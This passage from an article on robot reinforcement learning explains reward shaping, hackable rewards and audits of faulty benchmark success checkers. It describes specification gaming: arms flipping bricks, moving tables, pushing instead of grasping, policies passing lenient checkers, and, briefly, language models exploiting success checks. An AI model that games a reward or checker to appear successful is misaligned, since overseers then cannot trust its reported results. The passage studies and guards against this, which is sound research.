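A bonus of 0.25 for every step with the brick grasped, like the one Popov and colleagues used, does not have this form. Without discounting, the formula gives $\Phi(s) - \Phi(s) = 0$ to a robot that stays in one grasped state, but the bonus gives it 0.25. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the formula gives $-0.01\,\Phi(s)$ for staying put, so $\Phi$ would have to be −25 in every grasped state where the arm can stay still and 0 in every ungrasped one. Moving from an ungrasped state to one of those grasped states would then have to give a reward of −24.75, but the bonus gives 0.25.

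A potential-based version would set $\Phi$ to 0.25 when the brick counts as grasped and 0 otherwise. The arm would then gain 0.2475 on grasping the brick, lose 0.0025 at each step while holding it, and lose 0.25 on letting go, so it could no longer accumulate reward by holding the brick forever.

Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the guarantee also requires the original task reward to remain in the sum, so the theorem doesn't cover a learned reward model that replaces the task reward.

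The theorem's consequences for the flipped brick depend on whether the faulty condition sets only the shaping reward or defines the task itself. If it sets only the shaping reward and the true goal is a correctly defined stack, a potential-based bonus gives flipping no net benefit over a whole episode, even with the wrong reference point. A half-trained arm might still flip the brick for the immediate 0.2475, because the theorem covers which policy is best, not which policy training finds. If lifting is the whole task and the faulty condition defines it, flipping can remain the best policy. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) explains that this kind of shaping only avoids adding a second way for the reward to diverge from the designer's aim.

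Shaping rewards without this form remain common. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines shaping rewards that a language model wrote for simple grid worlds. One of the two main faults was "reward flooding", in which bonuses pile up without the agent finishing the task. On a small task of crossing a gap in lava, agents succeeded 64% of the time with no shaping and 38% with the language model's first attempt, though results varied widely between runs. Wang and colleagues flag possible flooding when the average reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. This check works only if the success condition is sound. If the same faulty height test determines both numbers, a robot that flips every brick would score high on both and would not be flagged.

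### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition of when a reward is open to exploitation at all. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its average return under the proxy, the reward that the designer actually wrote. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

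$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ improves the score and makes the real outcome worse.

The robot trained only to grasp with the wrong reference point is an example, because it can earn more by flipping the brick early than by lifting it properly. But a pair of reward functions can be hackable even when the best policy is the intended one. Under the faulty staged reward for stacking, without discounting, a fast stack earns 100, a flip earns 30, and a slow stack, in which the arm grasps the brick at step 120 and stacks it at step 140, earns 15. The fast stack is still the best policy, but a flip earns more than a slow stack.

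Skalse and colleagues prove that hackability is almost unavoidable if policies may choose actions at random. A proxy is unhackable over the set of all such policies only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same value. Restricting the set to nearly optimal policies doesn't help. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state, and small changes in its action probabilities can shift those visits in any direction the environment permits.

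In one of their examples, the true reward is a smooth bump and the proxy is a threshold, a step function that is constant inside some range and lower outside it. Suppose the proxy gives 1 inside the tolerance and 0 outside, while the true reward is 1 for a block exactly on target, 0.4 for a block just inside the tolerance, and 0.3 for a block just outside it. A robot that always stops just inside gets a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.4. A robot that is exactly right half the time and just outside the other half gets a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 0.65. The worse robot gets the higher proxy reward, even though the threshold never accepts an upside-down block or anything else that looks absurd.

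For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists, provided that the policies don't all visit the same states and actions equally often. In their example, a robot chooses which rooms to clean out of three, and its owner values all three equally. Rewarding the robot for two of the rooms is unhackable, because it never scores more for cleaning one room than for cleaning two. But rewarding it for the attic alone is hackable, because it scores more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both of the other rooms.

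These theorems are a guide for robot arms rather than a strict proof, because they assume finitely many states and actions, and an arm moves continuously. The definition also counts every reversed pair of policies, even those that training would never encounter, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward does not always lead to hacking. They cite an experiment in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote imperfect rewards by hand for nine settings, and training led to hacking in five of them.

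## Other rewards met by pushing, moving the table or passing through objects

In the simulated Fetch tasks, the positions of the block and its goal are both measured relative to the room. The *Specification Gaming Examples* list includes a 2018 case in which the arm was supposed to slide the block across a table to its goal. The reward worked as intended only if the table stayed still, but the arm moved the table, and the block moved with it.

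Measuring the block's position and the goal from a corner of the table would have removed this incentive, because a block that travels with the table doesn't move relative to it. But an arm could then hold the block still and drag the table underneath it. Fixing the table to the floor of the simulation prevents both behaviors.

### A disabled gripper and overlapping parts

Designers also make assumptions about what the robot can do. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes from researchers who breed programs instead of training them. A computer generates many candidates, keeps those that do best by some measure, and varies them to make the next generation. In one anecdote, experimenters had disabled a robot arm's gripper, and the search found a way to strike a box so that the impact forced the gripper open. The experimenters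 had expected the gripper to stay shut, but its fingers could still move when something pushed on them.

Lehman and colleagues compare such results to stories in which a genie grants a wish too literally. They note that some surprises expose hidden bugs, while others are clever solutions that the investigators had thought impossible. The forced gripper looks more like a clever solution, at least if a real gripper would withstand the blow.

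Overlap between parts is a simulator bug. A simulator calculates contact forces in small time steps, and two parts that press together hard enough can sink into each other before the forces separate them. This matters most for tight fits. If a hole is 0.5 mm wider than a peg, an overlap of 1 mm is enough to let in a misaligned peg that would jam against the rim in reality. A reward for the peg's depth, or for its closeness to the goal pose, is just as high when the peg goes through the wall of the hole as when it is inserted correctly.

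Tang and colleagues dealt with this in *IndustReal* (2023), a project that trained robots in simulation to assemble real parts. They reduced the credit for attempts in which parts overlapped, with larger reductions for deeper overlaps. They also based the reward on a *signed distance function*, which gives the distance from any point to a shape's surface and is negative inside the shape. The program places the part's shape at its goal pose and measures the distance to it from many points on the part's current surface. If all the distances are zero, the part is where it should be.

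Unlike the distance between two reference points, this measure detects a tilted peg. Turning a plain round peg about its axis doesn't lower the score, which is right because it doesn't affect the fit. But the measure doesn't take the route into account, so a peg that passes through the wall into the goal pose scores as well as one that was inserted properly. The penalty for overlap is therefore still necessary.

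Krakovna and colleagues argue that such cases are not limited to simulations. In one of their examples, a simulated robot that had to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which they attribute to the designer's wrong assumptions about the simulated physics. Designers can make similar mistakes about the real world, for instance by assuming that a traffic system's software has no security holes. The moved table supports their argument, since many real tables slide when a robot leans on them.

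### A push where the demonstrations had a grasp

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, describe a harder case to classify. They trained a vision-language-action model, a neural network that produces robot movements from camera images and a written instruction. The model first learned to imitate 1,000 demonstrations of each task, then practised by reinforcement learning in 1,000 simulated scenarios. The tasks came from RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots.

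The second stage used a sparse reward with no terms for distance, grasping or speed, and every action in an attempt received the same value.

In one task, the robot has to move a can to a spot beside a pot. In every demonstration, the arm grasps the can, carries it and puts it down. After reinforcement learning, the arm pushed the can to the spot without grasping it. The same happened in tasks that require placing one object to the left or right of another. Li and colleagues call this "pushcut", short for "push-driven shortcut".

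| Task | Success after imitation | Success after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Can beside pot | 28.1% | 61.2% |
| Object to the left of another | 37.5% | 45.3% |
| Object to the right of another | 28.7% | 37.5% |

Li and colleagues do not separate successful pushes from successful grasps, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from pushing.

Without any demonstrations of these tasks, the model never succeeded, so it received no reward and learned nothing. The pushing therefore developed from a policy that had learned to grasp. The arm may have fumbled a grasp, accidentally pushed the can into place, and received the same reward of 1 as for a perfect placement.

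Equal rewards for pushing and grasping do not mean that training treats them equally. The algorithm, called GRPO, runs a group of attempts from the same starting state and compares each reward $R_i$ with the others in the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

A positive $\hat{A}_i$ makes the actions in attempt $i$ more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose a group of eight attempts contains one push, which succeeds, and seven grasps, of which two succeed. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Each success then gets +1.29 and each failure gets −0.77, so the push gets +1.29 and the grasps average −0.18. Pushing becomes more common because it fails less often, even though the reward for success is the same.

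The update also averages over the actions in each attempt, so actions in short successful attempts get more weight than actions in long ones. This slightly favours quick methods, although the reward doesn't depend on time.

Other choices made it easier to depart from the demonstrations. During training, Li and colleagues sampled actions more randomly than usual, raised the limit on how much an update can increase the probability of a rare action, and removed the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy (the *KL penalty*). In a separate test on other tasks, removing this penalty slightly improved results and cut training time by about 10%. They did not test whether the pushing would still appear with the penalty in place.

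Li and colleagues present the push as a discovery and compare it to the "aha moment" reported for DeepSeek-R1, a language model that developed new ways of reasoning when its training rewarded correct answers. They argue that imitation can only reproduce the demonstrated pattern, while a reward for the outcome alone lets the robot find another. In an earlier version of the paper, *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025), they also say that training gradually eliminates less efficient behaviours. Neither version compares how long pushing and grasping take, so the only support for the efficiency claim is the success rates and the reasonable guess that skipping a grasp saves time.

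### When is an unintended solution a failure?

Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from the flipped brick to Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts and proved pivotal in its second game against Lee Sedol. They say there is no objective way to tell the two kinds apart, and that whether a solution counts as a failure depends on the purpose. A robot that exploits a loophole has failed if the goal is to stack bricks, but it is a good result for somebody testing a learning algorithm, because the algorithm found a new way to do what the reward specified.

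There may be no general rule, but there are several tests that one can try on the flip and the push.

The flip fails the task under any reasonable wording, because the red brick is not on the blue one. Whether the push satisfies its task depends on the wording used. RLinf's *RL with RoboTwin Benchmark*, the documentation of a training toolkit, describes the task as "Move a can to beside the pot", which the push satisfies. Baidu's *Robotwin 2.0 快速实践*, a quick-start guide, reproduces a longer description that requires the robot to pick up the can, grasp it and move it upward, none of which the push does.

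The longer description was probably meant as directions for writing a program that performs the task, rather than as a definition of success. Other entries in the same list name programming functions, and the one for placing an object to the left of another suggests subtracting 0.13 from a coordinate. Directions like these need to give a method as well as a goal.

*Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) makes this distinction explicit by basing its reward on the task, not on the prompt the robot receives. If the task is to open a drawer, any attempt that opens it earns a reward of 1, even if the prompt was "pull the handle toward you" and the robot opened it some other way. Someone therefore has to decide which words state the goal and which only suggest a method before using the wording to judge an attempt.

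The flip also fails a check of the end state. The push passes if the can ends up upright in the right place, because the finished scene is then the same as after a grasp. The flipped drawer in Yin and colleagues' experiment also passes. But so does a peg that went through the wall of its hole, so a good end state isn't enough.

**Side effects.** Turning over a toy brick disturbs nothing else, but moving the table also moves everything on it. The side effects of a push depend on the scene, because a can pushed across the table may hit objects that an arm could have lifted it over. The RoboTwin 2.0 scenes include clutter, but Li and colleagues do not report whether the pushes disturbed any of it. A person might also object to a push that scratches the table or spills an open can, but neither would affect the reward unless the success condition covered it.

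The overlapping peg would not work on a real robot. The flip probably would, since a real arm can easily tip over a brick. Nobody knows whether the push would work. Li and colleagues ran real-robot trials, in which reinforcement learning raised the average success rate from 17.5% to 38.5%, but the tasks were stacking bowls, placing a cup, picking up a bottle and clicking a bell.

A push could fail on a real table because of friction. If an arm pushes slowly and horizontally at height $h$ on an upright can of radius $r$, and the friction coefficient between can and table is $\mu$, the can slides without tipping as long as

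$$\mu h < r$$

For a drinks can with a radius of 3.3 cm and a friction coefficient of $\mu = 0.3$, any push below 11 cm, which is nearly the can's full height, slides it without tipping it over. With $\mu = 0.6$, the limit is 5.5 cm. A policy that learned to push at 8 cm on a simulated table with the lower friction would knock the can over on a real table with the higher friction. Finding this problem would require testing the policy on a real table, or at least varying the friction in simulation.

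The flip passes two of these tests, leaving no mess and working on real hardware, but it is still plainly a failure because the bricks are not stacked. A solution must first reach the correct end state. The push does, so whether it is legitimate depends on whether anyone needed the can to be lifted off the table.

Pushing is a good solution, and perhaps a better one than grasping, for someone who just wants a can beside a pot on an otherwise empty table. The demonstrations are weak evidence against pushing, because they show that the demonstrator grasped the can but not that grasping was required. If the task is used to measure how well robots pick things up, however, the push is a failure, and an unknown part of the 61.2% shouldn't count. The comparison with the 28.1% before reinforcement learning is then also unreliable, because the two policies may have used different skills.

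If the grasp does matter, the definition of success has to include it. A pushed can and a carried can may end up in the same final state, so the intended set has to consist of whole attempts rather than final states, for instance those attempts in which the can leaves the table at some point and ends up beside the pot. Li and colleagues argue that such conditions on the procedure would have prevented the robot from finding the push. They are right, and this is a good reason not to add the conditions by default, but a designer who has a reason to rule out pushing still needs them.

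### Rewards and success checks written by a language model

A language model that writes reward code has to make the same decisions about what counts as success. Turcato, Iovino and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models*, let GPT-4 write both the reward and the test for success. They still require a person to describe the task and state the conditions for success and failure, with details of the geometry, because a model cannot easily infer the geometry from the simulator's code.

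They give an example of a reward that such a model might write for pushing an object to a target:

$$r = -d + \begin{cases} b & \text{if the robot touches the object} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the object to the target and $b$ is a bonus for touching the object. Both terms make sense, but the size of $b$ affects learning. Turcato and colleagues trained a simulated point that moves on a plane with the object permanently attached, so it always receives the bonus. It learned to reach the target much better with $b = 1$ than with $b = 10$. Because the bonus was the same everywhere, it couldn't change which behaviour was best, but the larger bonus made the differences between good and bad positions smaller relative to the total reward and therefore harder to learn from.

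A large bonus can also discourage pushing when the robot can lose contact with the object. If the object is 0.3 m from the target, a robot that touches it without moving it earns $b - 0.3$ per step, and one that has pushed it all the way earns $b$. Completing the push therefore adds 0.3 per step, while losing contact for a single step forfeits the bonus $b$. To make up for one step without contact, the robot needs more than 33 steps at the target if $b = 10$, but only four if $b = 1$.

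Other researchers have handled this by training repeatedly and letting the language model adjust the weights. Turcato and colleagues avoid the repeated training by adding a large final reward for success:

$$R_F = 10 \cdot T \cdot \max\Bigl(\sum_k r^{k}_{+},\, 1\Bigr)$$

$T$ is the maximum number of steps in an episode, and the $r^{k}_{+}$ are the bonuses at the final step. With 200 steps and a single touching bonus of 1, the final reward is 2,000, and the robot can collect at most 200 along the way. The final reward is provably at least ten times what the robot has already collected, as long as no bonus was ever higher than it is at the end. Stalling to collect bonuses, as the arm did when it held its brick and never stacked it, is therefore a poor strategy for a robot that can finish the task.

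A robot that can't yet finish the task may instead learn to fail quickly, unless another term penalizes failure. An episode also ends when the model's failure condition is met, and the formula has no separate penalty for failing. A robot that isn't touching the object loses 0.3 at every step, which adds up to 60 over 200 steps but only 1.5 if it fails at step 5.

The large final reward also makes a mistake in the success test more harmful. Under Popov and colleagues' staged reward, a flip earned less per step than a stack. But if GPT-4 writes a success test that accepts a flipped brick, the flip immediately earns at least ten times the total reward the robot could otherwise have collected, and the episode ends before the robot has tried anything else.

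## How often hand-written success checks are wrong

A benchmark for robot manipulation is a fixed set of tasks, usually simulated, on which researchers compare policies. Each simulated task has a *success checker*, a hand-written rule that reads the simulator's state and returns success or failure. These rules have the same form as the conditions in a geometric reward, so audits of them give an idea of how often people get such conditions wrong.

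*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited three current benchmarks: RoboTwin 2.0 (the source of the pushed can), RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo. It found faulty checkers in 49 of 142 tasks, about a third. On RoboTwin 2.0, however, correcting the faults changed the verdict on only 3% to 6% of each policy's attempts.

A *phantom success* is a success verdict when the robot has not done the task, and a *silent failure* is a failure verdict when it has. Song and colleagues judge both at the moment of the verdict. The benchmarks end an episode at the first success verdict, so anything the robot would have done afterwards doesn't count.

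### Testing states that the expert never reaches

Developers can test a checker on a scripted expert, a program that performs the task as intended. RoboTwin 2.0 keeps a starting scene only if its expert passes the checker there. But if the expert always sets the object down and opens its gripper, this test can't show how the checker treats an object the robot is still holding.

Song and colleagues therefore built SimAudit, which uses a language model to look for other states that the checker might misjudge. They illustrate its four stages with the task "place object stand", in which the robot has to place an object on a stand.

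The model writes down what the instruction requires and, separately, what the code accepts, so that the code doesn't affect how it interprets the task. Here the code accepts a result if the horizontal distance between the object and the stand is less than 3 cm and the latest command to both grippers was to open. It doesn't check the object's height or whether the object is touching the stand.

The model guesses up to four states in which the checker's result would differ from a person's judgment, and predicts the checker's result for each. In one of its guesses for this task, the robot holds an object above the stand and never sets it down.

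In the staging step, the model writes a short program that produces the state in the unmodified simulator, using the robot's own motions where possible. In this case, the arm grasped a computer mouse, carried it over the stand, lifted it and received the command to open its gripper. The checker returned failure before the command and success one physics step later. The episode ended with the mouse still in the gripper, 21 cm above the stand.

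A second model reviews each suspected defect using the instruction, pictures from several cameras and the checker's verdicts, but not the code. It confirms a defect only if the pictures show that a verdict disagrees with the instruction and the state could really occur. An object that floats in mid-air because the program put it there doesn't count.

The first model proposed 568 states, four per task. The checker gave the predicted verdict on 183 of them. The reviewer rejected about two thirds of those, leaving 61 distinct defects, of which 40 were phantom successes and 21 were silent failures. On RoboTwin 2.0, 91 candidates yielded 31 defects. Of the other 60, the reviewer found that 37 were unrealistic, 19 were wrong, three did not show the claimed state, and one was a repeat.

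Because trained judges make mistakes, two people independently checked all 61 defects and confirmed every one. They also checked 50 of the rejected candidates and found no real defects. The first model may have missed other defects, so at least a third of the tasks have one. An audit costs $0.78 and takes 18 minutes per task on average.

### Five causes, and why the benchmarks differ

Song and colleagues assign each defect one main cause.

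| Cause | Fault in the checker | Example | RoboTwin 2.0 | RoboCasa365 | RoboDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | Omits something the instruction requires | A bottle that the robot should shake passes once it is 3 cm off the table | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Unstated requirement | Adds something the instruction doesn't mention | Two bottles, picked up as instructed, fail because they are not at the centre of the table | 5 | 1 | 9 |
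| Proxy signal | Reads an indirect signal instead of the physical state | An open command counts as a release while the fingers are still closed | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Loose geometry | Uses a region or threshold that is too generous | A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside it | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Transient success | Gives its verdict before the scene settles | A stack of three blocks passes just before it topples | 1 | 2 | 0 |

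Most of these causes can produce only one kind of error. Omitting a condition, drawing a region too large or deciding too early makes the check accept states it should reject, which produces phantom successes. An extra requirement makes it reject states it should accept, which produces silent failures.

A success check that relies on a proxy signal can pass a failed attempt (a phantom success) or fail a successful one (a silent failure). RoboTwin's checkers treat a gripper as open if the last command was above 0.8 and as closed if it was below 0.2, regardless of where the fingers are. In one task, the robot passes for placing a mouse that it is still holding. In another, a cup is standing on its coaster and the arm has moved away, but the attempt is marked as a failure because the last gripper command was 0.7. RoboTwin 2.0 has 20 phantom successes and 11 silent failures.

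RoboCasa365 has 17 phantom successes and one silent failure. Many of its tasks share a few placement checks that test only contact and horizontal distance, so one lenient check affects every task that uses it. Fruit lying beside an overturned colander counts as being in the colander, and an upside-down mug under a coffee machine's spout counts as ready for coffee.

RoboDojo has nine silent failures, where the check rejects a completed task, and three phantom successes, where it accepts an incomplete one, so its simulated success rates tend to be too low. The most common fault is requiring a particular orientation for an object that looks the same after half a turn, such as a tile with the digit 8. The ADI measure has the opposite problem, because it can ignore a rotation that matters.

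Some phantom successes are less serious than they look. In ten of the RoboTwin defects, the checker returned success while the robot was still holding the object. When Song and colleagues let these episodes continue and commanded the gripper to open, the object ended up in the right place every time. The toppling stack, by contrast, was falling within 60 milliseconds of the success verdict, but the episode had already ended.

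### What the errors do to published scores

To measure the effect on real policies, Song and colleagues repaired the checkers, for example by testing contact forces and requiring success to last. They then ran released policies and scored each attempt with both the original and the repaired checker. The policy kept running after the original checker registered success, so a robot that was slow to let go could still pass the repaired one.

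| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Change in success rate (percentage points) | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | All 50 | −2.7 to −3.9 | 3.1% to 5.6% |
| RoboCasa365 | 13 with known defects | 0 to −3.8 | 0% to 6.1% |
| RoboDojo | 11 with known defects | +0.9 to +9.1 | 0.9% to 9.1% |

The highest figure, 9.1%, is for a policy called VPP on RoboDojo. It represents only ten of 110 attempts, and all ten were silent failures. The attempts were on tasks with known defects, so the share across the whole benchmark would probably be lower.

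The rankings stayed the same on all three benchmarks, partly because most of the policies' original success rates were far apart. On RoboTwin 2.0, they ranged from 46% to 94%. The repair could matter when two policies were closer. On RoboDojo, it cut the top policy's lead over VPP from 5.5 points to 0.9, or one attempt out of 110.

Averages also hide large errors on individual tasks. In "click bell", the robot has to press a bell, but the original checker accepts contact points that the simulator reports even across an air gap of up to 2 cm. With the repaired checker, the success rate of a policy called X-VLA fell from 95% to 20%. The policy π0.5 lost all its successes on this task, while LingBot-VA kept all of them. In "move stapler pad", a policy called Evo-1 had no successes under the original checker but succeeded in most episodes under the repaired one. It had been putting the stapler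 on the pad correctly, but the original checker rejected the placements for being a few degrees off an angle that the instruction doesn't mention.

The number of defects of each kind poorly predicts how often they affect scores. The repairs removed 175 phantom successes across the five RoboTwin policies. In 92 of these, the checker counted a press although the robot hadn't touched the object, and in 50 the success didn't last. Only 15 came from judging a grasp by the gripper command, although such checks made up nearly half of the benchmark's defects. Early credit for a release often doesn't show up in this comparison, because a policy that later lets go of the object passes both the original and repaired checkers.

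### An audit in which the rankings changed

Other researchers had already found individual faults by hand. In *Faster and Better?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated why some methods that speed up a robot policy by approximating its computations had published scores higher than the original policy's on some tasks. Approximation should not make a policy more skilful. They plotted the objects' paths against the regions that the checkers accept, examined the code, and extended the search to seven benchmarks. They found 22 bugs and four broader design limitations.

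Both kinds of checker error favoured the faster policies. In "place shoe", the instruction says only to put the shoe on a mat, but the checker also requires the toe to point a certain way. Accepting either direction raised the original policy from 65% to 74% and one accelerated version from 68% to 69%, which put the original ahead. In "put bottles dustbin", another accelerated version knocked a bottle off the table, and it rolled into the accepted region. Chen and colleagues added a condition that the gripper must have been above the bin shortly before the bottle entered. The accelerated version then dropped from 28% to 22%, while the original stayed at 24%.

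The choice of tolerance can also change which policy scores higher. In a scanning task, when the allowed sideways error was 25 mm, the original policy succeeded 31% of the time and one accelerated version succeeded 36% of the time. At 50 mm, the original succeeded 58% of the time and the accelerated version 50%. The instruction doesn't specify a tolerance, so neither result is obviously the right one.

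These reversals don't contradict the stable rankings in Song and colleagues' study, which compared different policies on averages over many tasks. Chen and colleagues compared close variants of one policy task by task, starting with tasks on which the results looked suspicious, so small errors were much more likely to change the order. Some reversals may also be partly chance, since a lead of two or five points on a single task can easily come from random variation.

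Some bugs were in the scenes or instructions rather than the checkers. In one RoboCasa task, the objects sometimes started on the counter that was also their destination, so the task was complete before the robot moved. When Chen and colleagues excluded such scenes, π0.5's success rate fell from 20% to 0%. In a variant of the benchmark LIBERO, the instruction was to turn on a stove, but the checker required the stove to be off. Correcting outdated instructions of this kind raised the original policy's success rate on one group of tasks from 0.4% to 53.2%.

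Even when a checker is correct, a high score may not mean what people think it means. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) took the checkers as given and examined the scores. They trained a small network that cannot read instructions and is given the task number instead. It came within one percentage point of the best published result on three of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. They also found that only 19.8% of the claimed records on LIBERO can be shown to be statistically significant from the published averages. The other improvements may be real, but the averages aren't enough to show it.

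### Correct placements that the simulator undoes

A checker can also be right about the final state and still record a simulator error as a robot failure. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt in which LingBot-VA placed a can in a basket and released it. The can's speed then jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second within one physics step, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out of the basket, and the checker returned failure.

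Zhou and colleagues built a tool called SimuGuard that records every physics step, flags sudden motion of this kind, and can replay an episode exactly with one setting changed. They traced the problem to PhysX, the physics engine that RoboTwin uses. The engine has a fixed threshold below which it treats a triangle as having no area, and small pieces of a thin basket wall fall below it. The engine then reports that the can and the wall overlap when they are actually apart. In the cases on this task, the median false overlap was 21.5 mm. The engine tries to remove an overlap within a single 4-millisecond step, which requires a speed of

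$$\frac{0.0215\ \text{m}}{0.004\ \text{s}} \approx 5.4\ \text{m/s}$$

These false contacts were concentrated in five tasks that involve placing objects in thin-walled containers or stacking bowls. They occurred in 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures on those tasks, though the simulator did not necessarily cause all 40. When Zhou and colleagues replayed the same actions with a limit on how fast the engine could push objects apart, 21 of the failures became successes. Ten successes became failures, because some objects had originally bounced into acceptable positions.

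Reducing the threshold removed the false contacts. In new attempts on the five tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded 98 times out of 100, up from 89. Its success rate barely changed on 39 other tasks. The false contacts had also affected the scripted expert, so RoboTwin had been discarding some scenes in which the expert placed the object correctly.

The problem is much rarer in some other simulators. Zhou and colleagues found it in two of 400 attempts on LIBERO and five of 300 on RoboCasa, both of which use a different physics engine. They found another error on the RoboLab benchmark, in which objects stuck to a fully open gripper, so even measuring the position of the fingers wouldn't prove that the robot had let go.

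### From scoring a policy to training it

A policy can exploit a faulty checker without having been trained on its output. X-VLA and π0.5 learn mainly by imitating demonstrations, and imitation is imperfect. A robot may stop slightly too high when pressing a bell, or send a command of 0.7 instead of 1 when opening its gripper. The scripted expert never makes these mistakes, so nobody has tested the checker on the states they lead to, and some of those states happen to pass.

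In imitation learning, such false successes are accidents, and the policy gains nothing from repeating them. When the check's result affects training, the policy can gain from repeating them. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, points out that the same simple check often scores benchmarks, selects training data and supplies the reward. It adds that researchers report a checker's error rate far less often than the success rates it produces.

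Selecting training data with a faulty checker passes the checker's errors on to the next policy. About 10% of π0.5's original successes on RoboTwin 2.0 were phantom successes, in which the robot hadn't properly completed the task. If a new policy were trained only on the attempts that passed, about one in ten of its examples would be a phantom success.

Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, because it makes any behavior that passes the check more common. A robot trained by imitation lowers the mouse onto the stand because the demonstrator did. A robot trained to pass the check earns the full reward by commanding the gripper to open 21 cm up, and the episode ends before the mouse can fall. Lowering the mouse takes longer and adds chances to fail, so training would tend to eliminate that step. The measured success rate would rise, but a real robot with the same policy would drop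 the mouse.

A check that rejects a real success usually does less damage in training than one that accepts a failure. If a robot earns nothing for placing a shoe on the mat pointing one way, it will learn to point it the other way, and the shoe will still end up on the mat. The robot learns more slowly, though, and picks up a preference for one direction that the task didn't require.

The size of these effects in practice is unknown. Wan and colleagues note that researchers have so far shown language models exploiting success checks in this way on reasoning problems, but have not shown robot policies doing so. The flipped brick is an older robotic example, but the fault there was in an intermediate reward. *SimpleVLA-RL* used the simulator's success check as the only reward on 12 RoboTwin 2.0 tasks, including "put bottles dustbin", where success rose from 42.2% to 60.9%. If its checker had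 the fault that Chen and colleagues later found, a bottle knocked off the table could have earned the same reward as one dropped into the bin. The published success rates don't separate the two.

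## Stricter conditions: full pose, contact, rest and duration

When a robot can satisfy a condition without doing the task, the obvious remedy is to add another condition. The rule that led the robot to flip the brick tested only the height of the red brick's bottom face. The table starts with that rule and tightens it step by step until little satisfies it except a red brick standing properly on the blue one.

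| Change to the rule | Wrong configurations it removes | Wrong configurations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the red brick's lowest point instead of its bottom face | Red brick on the table, whichever way up | Brick in mid-air, across the back of the hand, or upside down on the blue brick |
| Require its top face to be above its bottom face | Upside-down bricks | Upright brick held anywhere high enough |
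| Require its bottom face to line up with the blue brick's top face | Bricks in the wrong place or at the wrong angle | Brick held in, or just above, the right place |
| Require contact with the blue brick | Brick hovering just above the blue one | Brick still in the fingers |
| Require the robot to let go | Brick that only the hand keeps in place | Brick sliding or toppling off |
| Require the brick to be at rest | Brick in motion | Brick that has only just begun to topple |
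| Require all of this for one second | Brick about to fall | Stack that falls later |

### A height that flipping cannot raise

Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning by Playing*, trained a real Jaco arm to lift a block. Their reward for lifting depended on the height $z_{\min}$ of the block's lowest point above the table, in centimetres:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1.5 & \text{if } z_{\min} > 7.5 \\ 0 & \text{if } z_{\min} < 0.5 \\ z_{\min}/7.5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

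The height of the block's lowest point stays at zero while the block touches the table, so the arm gets no lifting reward for flipping or tipping it. That reward starts only when the whole block is 5 mm clear of the table. The arm also had simple rewards for opening its fingers, closing them and moving its hand to the block. It learned to lift in about 1,200 episodes, or ten hours, and then succeeded in every one of about 50 test trials.

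Finding the lowest point takes more information than finding the centre. For a cube with edge $a$ and its centre at height $z_c$,

$$z_{\min} = z_c - \frac{a}{2}\,\bigl(|u_1| + |u_2| + |u_3|\bigr)$$

where $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ are the vertical components of unit vectors along the cube's three axes. The sum is 1 when the cube is flat and $\sqrt{3}$ when it stands on a corner, so the program has to know the cube's orientation. For an irregular object it also needs the shape.

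Like any height rule, this one can be satisfied by a block resting on something else. In their simulated experiments, Riedmiller and colleagues used a 5 cm cube and a 5 by 5 by 8 cm block. If the larger block stood on end with the cube on top, the cube's lowest point would be at 8 cm, and it would earn the full 1.5 for being lifted even with the arm nowhere near it.

### Upright, and in line with the other brick

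Krakovna and colleagues propose a more complete specification for the brick task. Besides being high enough, the red brick must have its top face above its bottom face, and its bottom face must align with the blue brick's top face. They warn that it is easy to miss one of these criteria.

Requiring the top face to be higher rules out the flip, but it is a weak test alone because a brick tilted by 80° still passes. Requiring alignment excludes most of the unintended poses, but alignment needs a definition, such as the two faces being within a few millimetres and a few degrees of each other. The program should measure alignment in the blue brick's own frame, as the original stacking condition did.

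Measuring the red brick's pose only in the blue brick's frame creates a new loophole. If the arm joins the bricks and then knocks the pair onto its side, the relative pose is still correct, but the red brick is now beside the blue one instead of on top of it. The test of which face is higher rejects this pair because it uses the room's frame.

### Contact, release and rest

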